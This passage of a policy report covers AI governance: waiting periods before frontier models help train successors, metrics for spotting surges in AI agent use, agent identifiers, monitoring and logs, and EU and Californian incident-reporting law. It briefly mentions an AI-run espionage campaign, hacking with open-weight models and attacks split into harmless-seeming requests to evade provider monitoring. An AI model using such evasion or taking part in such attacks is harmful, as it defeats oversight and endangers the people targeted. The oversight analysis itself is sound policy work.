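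The opposing view, which Toner attributes to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is that governments should keep such models from malicious people indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding the models' parameters and requiring safeguards. Toner thinks each measure may have a place, and favours limited restrictions that delay the spread, because delay lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting people start preparing earlier. She objects to trying to stop the spread permanently, which would require more and more surveillance and work less and less well. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical material that inspectors can look for.

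*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more work on adaptation, as a complement to limits on the models themselves.

The hacking attacks of 2026 show that organisations can waste a buffer. Anthropic published its report on the AI-run espionage campaign in November 2025, about ten months before attacks rose in Britain and Japan, yet many organisations still had not fixed flaws they had known about for years.

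They also show that the gap between models doesn't reliably predict when the buffer will end. Attacks rose only once easy-to-use frameworks appeared, about five months after open-weight models had probably become good enough, and nobody could have counted on that delay. Toner acknowledges a similar danger, that a new technique could suddenly make models already released much better at hacking. Defenders therefore need to watch for new tools as well as new models.

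### A wait before a model helps build its successor

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One of its five principles for AI legislation is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the model to make future ones more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

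The rule covers only this one use, so a company could still sell the new model to the public on the first day, and the wait would not directly slow its spread among customers. But AI companies are the clearest example of where the tools already exist. Their researchers have coding agents, large numbers of chips and the programs that trained the previous model, so a new model can speed up their work as soon as they are allowed to use it. The wait would restore a delay that those tools have removed.

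Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). It also delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Critics mostly object that the wait is too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

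Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates, which he stresses are very uncertain. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He likes the idea of a waiting period and sees some value in Anthropic practising with 14 days, but wants a longer one. He estimates that postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

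Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. Even if we were six model generations away from an AI that nobody could stop, and all progress halted during each 14-day wait, the waits would add only 84 days in total. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems, whether or not its competitors do.

The numbers reflect a disagreement about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes careful companies can make the risks very small, and he opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks the research will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would need an agreement. If Lifland is right, a wait of 60 or 90 days could be useful practice but would not be enough time by itself.

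A delay can also give a company time to test a model. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company register each new version of a model with an auditor and use it only for safety tests for a fixed number of days. The company could continue training in the meantime, because if it stopped, untried improvements in method would build up.

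At 50,000 test tasks a day, 14 days of testing would find most failures that occur more than once in about 230,000 tasks, and 60 days would find most that occur more than once in a million. But some problems develop slowly, for example when large groups of agents work together or when an agent keeps memories over a long period. annawang expects these to become more common as models improve, and suggests a wait of ten days at first, possibly increasing to 90.

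## What to measure before and after a release

Safety tests before a release cannot show how many people will use a model or how closely they will supervise it. They also miss changes in the tools around it, such as the easy-to-use frameworks that appeared shortly before the hacking attacks of autumn 2026.

Noticing a jump early requires four groups of measurements. Readiness covers the connectors, accounts and permissions a field already has. Capability covers how well each new model does the field's work with the field's own tools. Use covers how much work people give to agents and how they supervise that work. Harm covers incidents and near misses, which are mistakes that somebody caught in time.

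| Group | What to measure | Who has the figures | What is public in 2026 | Possible warning value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Connectors, accounts and permissions in place, including unused ones | Makers of the field's software, and their customers | Directories of connectors; very little about permissions | Half the organisations in a field could start using an agent by changing a setting |
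| Capability | Success on the field's own tasks, at 50%, 90% and 99% reliability | Model developers and outside testers | METR's time horizons, mainly for software and without 99% figures | Errors fall to four times the rate the field would accept |
| Use | Actions per week in each field; shares that people approve or interrupt | Model providers and makers of the field's software | Occasional studies such as Anthropic's; download counts for MCP | Growth is twice its average for the previous six months, in two readings running |
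| Harm | Incidents and near misses per 10,000 actions | Organisations that use agents, and some regulators | Crash reports for cars; breach reports in Japan; little about other agents | The rate of near misses doubles, or one person dies |

The warning values are only starting points. A field in which mistakes are easy to undo could set them higher.

### Repeat prescriptions as an example

Suppose hospitals start using agents to renew repeat prescriptions. The agent reads a patient's record, checks recent blood tests and other medicines, and drafts a renewal for a pharmacist to approve or reject. Agents already work with medical records. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, retrieving patients' records was one of the riskiest groups of actions, with an average risk score of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Claude assigned these scores, and some of the calls may have been simulations.

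Readiness can be high while use is still low. Imagine a region with 100 hospitals, 60 of which have installed a connector between their records system and an agent. Five let the agent draft prescriptions, and the other 55 let it only read records. Those 55 could allow drafting by changing a setting, so the region's readiness has already passed the warning value. The company that makes the records system can easily count these permissions, but an outsider would have to ask every hospital.

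It also matters what the waiting agents could do if hospitals gave them more freedom. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that controls it, without running the agent. An inspector could look this way for agents that can send a prescription without a pharmacist's approval, even if no hospital has switched that feature on.

To measure capability, testers could run each new model in a copy of the records system filled with invented patients. Suppose hospitals would stop checking every renewal once the agent made fewer than one serious mistake in 2,000. The warning value would then be one in 500. If errors kept falling at the pace implied by tenfold yearly growth in time horizons, hospitals would have about seven months' notice, although a single large improvement could eliminate that notice. Testers would need about 1,500 renewals without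 a serious mistake to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 500.

Use should be measured separately in each field. Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. If medicine accounted for 1% of calls and human involvement in those calls fell from 90% to 50%, the overall figure would drop by only 0.4 percentage points. Involvement is also lower on harder tasks, at 67% of calls on complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest, so a fall may just mean that people are giving agents harder work.

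A fall in individual approvals can be harmless, because people may be watching for problems instead, as Claude Code's experienced users did. It would be more worrying if pharmacists approved fewer drafts individually and also stepped in less. If the time they spend on each approval falls from 40 seconds to four, they have probably stopped reading the drafts.

Near misses give earlier warning than injuries because there are more of them. Suppose pharmacists catch 49 of every 50 dangerous drafts, and one in ten of those they miss injures a patient. That would make 490 near misses for every injury. If the hospitals recorded 49 near misses a week and the agent began writing twice as many dangerous drafts, the count would rise to 98 in the first week. Injuries would go from one every ten weeks to one every five, which would take months to notice.

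But a pharmacist who approves every draft without reading it also reports no near misses. Hospitals could check whether pharmacists are reading the drafts by adding a few deliberately wrong ones to the queue and cancelling any that are approved. They should also report the number of renewals alongside the number of mistakes. Tesla's crash reports are hard to interpret because they lack the equivalent figure, the distance driven.

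### How often to look

If use doubles every *D* months and someone reviews it every *T* months, the rise between reviews is:

rise between reviews = 2<sup>*T*/*D*</sup>

The table compares use that doubles every month with use that grows 10% a month.

| Time between reviews | Rise if use doubles monthly | Rise if use grows 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.2-fold | 1.02-fold |
| Two weeks | 1.4-fold | 1.04-fold |
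| One month | 2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Three months | 8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| One year | 4,096-fold | 3.1-fold |

A quarterly review is adequate for steady growth of 10% a month but far too slow for monthly doubling. ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls grew at a rate of almost double per month in 2026.

Any delay after the review adds to the interval. If analysts need a month to produce a quarterly report and the developer needs another month to act on it, up to five months can pass before anything changes. Usage that doubles every month can grow 32-fold in that time.

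Frequent reviews also produce more false alarms, especially when counts are small. A hospital that averages four near misses a week will record eight or more in about one week in 20 by chance alone. Combining figures from many hospitals reduces this problem. Waiting for a second high reading also helps, but it can take up to two review periods. If use doubles every month, it will nearly double over two fortnightly periods and grow 64-fold over two quarterly ones.

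It makes sense to review usage every week or two, because the counts are large and computers collect them automatically. Readiness changes more slowly and could wait for a monthly review. Events such as a new model, a popular new connector or a change in default permissions should prompt an extra review within days. Even a weekly review could have missed the start of the jump that followed ChatGPT's switch to automatic model selection.

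### What a model provider can and cannot see

Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model it runs on, so it can follow a piece of work there from the first request to the last, including the user's interruptions. When customers build their own agents on its API, Anthropic sees each request with its instructions and the conversation so far, but has "no reliable way" to link separate requests into one session of work.

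The same total of 30,000 requests in an hour could come from 1,000 agents that each renew one prescription, or from ten agents that each work through a long list. The second pattern would suggest that people trust agents with much longer tasks. A criminal could also divide an attack into requests that each seem harmless.

Anthropic also cannot see what happens after the model replies. It doesn't know whether a financial trade that Claude ordered took place, and it believes many apparent attempts to steal data were security tests. If a pharmacist reviews drafts inside the hospital's own software, the provider may count those drafts as unsupervised. When classifying, Claude also sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The 73% figure could therefore be wrong in either direction, though Anthropic treats its estimates as upper limits.

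The figures cover only one company's models. If Anthropic's share of medical agents fell from 40% to 20% while the total number doubled, Anthropic would see no change in its own count. If providers shared weekly totals for each field, a regulator could add them up without seeing anyone's prompts.

Even those totals would leave out the use of open-weight models, which a hospital might run on its own computers to keep patients' records private. The services that agents connect to are often better placed to measure use than the model's developer. A hospital's records system receives every request for a record, whichever model is behind it, but it may not be able to distinguish an agent's request from a person's.

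### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, examine three ways to fill these gaps: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier is a label that shows an AI agent is involved. In a request to a records system, it could be a short line of text like those browsers send to websites. It might show only that an agent made the request, or identify which one. It could also link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, its test results, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people responsible for it. A hospital could then reject agents that had not passed a security test, and an investigator could find out who ran an agent that had caused harm.

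Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can stop them. This works best for clear rules, such as a ban on renewing certain drugs or a limit on renewals per hour. The software could pause an agent that exceeded the limit until the user confirmed the work, as banks do with suspicious payments. It could also look for patterns across many agents, since thousands of agents moving money at once can cause trouble even if each transfer is normal. The software doesn't have to keep a record, which matters to customers with confidential data.

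Activity logs let investigators work out later what went wrong. They are the only one of the three measures that helps with harm nobody recognised at the time. But an auditor who finds a mistake after a year can use the log only if it still exists. Chan and colleagues note that some cloud companies promised business customers not to keep logs, and that Google's version allowed it to keep them for just 72 hours.

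All three measures have drawbacks. If agents handle a person's shopping, money and medical appointments, a record of the agents' actions also documents that person's life, and a government or company could misuse it. Chan and colleagues suggest giving regulators only totals in most cases, and requiring a good reason before anyone sees a named person's records. For example, a health authority could count prescription renewals without learning who takes which medicine.

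The measures could also concentrate power. To find agents that run on open-weight models, governments could ask cloud companies to look for customers who run very large numbers of agents. But a few companies dominate cloud computing, so this would amount to monitoring much of society. Banks and other services could instead accept only agents with identifiers from approved companies. People might then have to use those companies' agents, even if the agents collected too much data or worked badly in their language.

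Chan and colleagues propose ways to limit this. An independent body could issue identifiers for free, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt does with the certificates that secure websites. Services could require identifiers only for dangerous work, such as ordering pathogens, or courts could be more lenient with users who had adopted one voluntarily. Chan and colleagues do not recommend adopting the measures immediately. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) goes further and says governments should actively support standards for identifiers and work with developers to understand how agents behave.

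Agent identifiers seem well worth trying in hospitals, where the records system already controls who can see what. They would do little about hacking, because an attacker doesn't ask the target for access and an agent can imitate a person using a website. Cloud companies are also unlikely to notice a few agents running on rented computers. Victims' reports will probably remain the best source of figures on attacks that use open-weight models.

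### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act contains duties similar to those this scheme needs, but most of them have little practical effect yet. The official text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Where relevant, providers must also study how the systems interact with other AI. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans.

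Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives limits of ten days if someone has died and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These periods start when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital takes six weeks to discover an injury and the provider then takes all 15 days to report it, agent use that doubles monthly will have grown nearly fourfold between the injury and the report.

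The reporting duty formally began on August 2, 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73* page. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the duties in both articles apply to almost no systems. Even afterwards, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

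The July changes left the duties for general-purpose models in force, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Developers of the most powerful of these models must track and report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Companies that sign the code agree to send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They also agree to look for incidents in news reports and research, and to let users report them.

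The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One regulator could therefore compare incidents across the leading companies' own agents, rather than each country seeing only its share of those incidents.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that train the largest models. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. These incidents include losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They also include harm from a catastrophic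 risk, defined in a California State Assembly analysis as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The largest developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are usually due every three months, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, although a company can propose another reasonable schedule. Few other legal duties cover a company's use of its own models before release.

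The public will learn little from the Californian reports. People cannot obtain them through records requests, and companies can ask the state to remove trade secrets before legislators see them, according to CalMatters (2025). The state will publish annual summaries starting in 2027. These may help researchers understand past incidents, but they will come too late to warn anyone of a jump.

The prescription agent could cause a lot of harm without triggering either law. If it counts as a medical device, Article 73 will require its provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because injuries fall under the rules for medical devices. If it only fetches records, its provider may have no duties. When the European Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. In California, a patient's death from a wrong dose would probably not trigger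 the law unless the developer had lost control of the model.

Both laws leave out near misses. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), the AI Act does not require anyone to report incidents that are not serious. Neither law requires anyone to publish how many organisations have connected an agent, what permissions they have given it, how much people use agents in each field, or how often users approve an agent's actions or interrupt it. SB 53 requires developers to describe a new model's capabilities before they release it, but they don't have to test it with a hospital's records system or report its reliability on a pharmacist's tasks.

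Monthly use by field would be the easiest of these figures to add, because providers can already estimate it from tool calls. Approval rates would be the next most useful, provided regulators treat them as information and not as a target. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic collected its own figures voluntarily, and no law requires it to repeat the study or its competitors to produce one.
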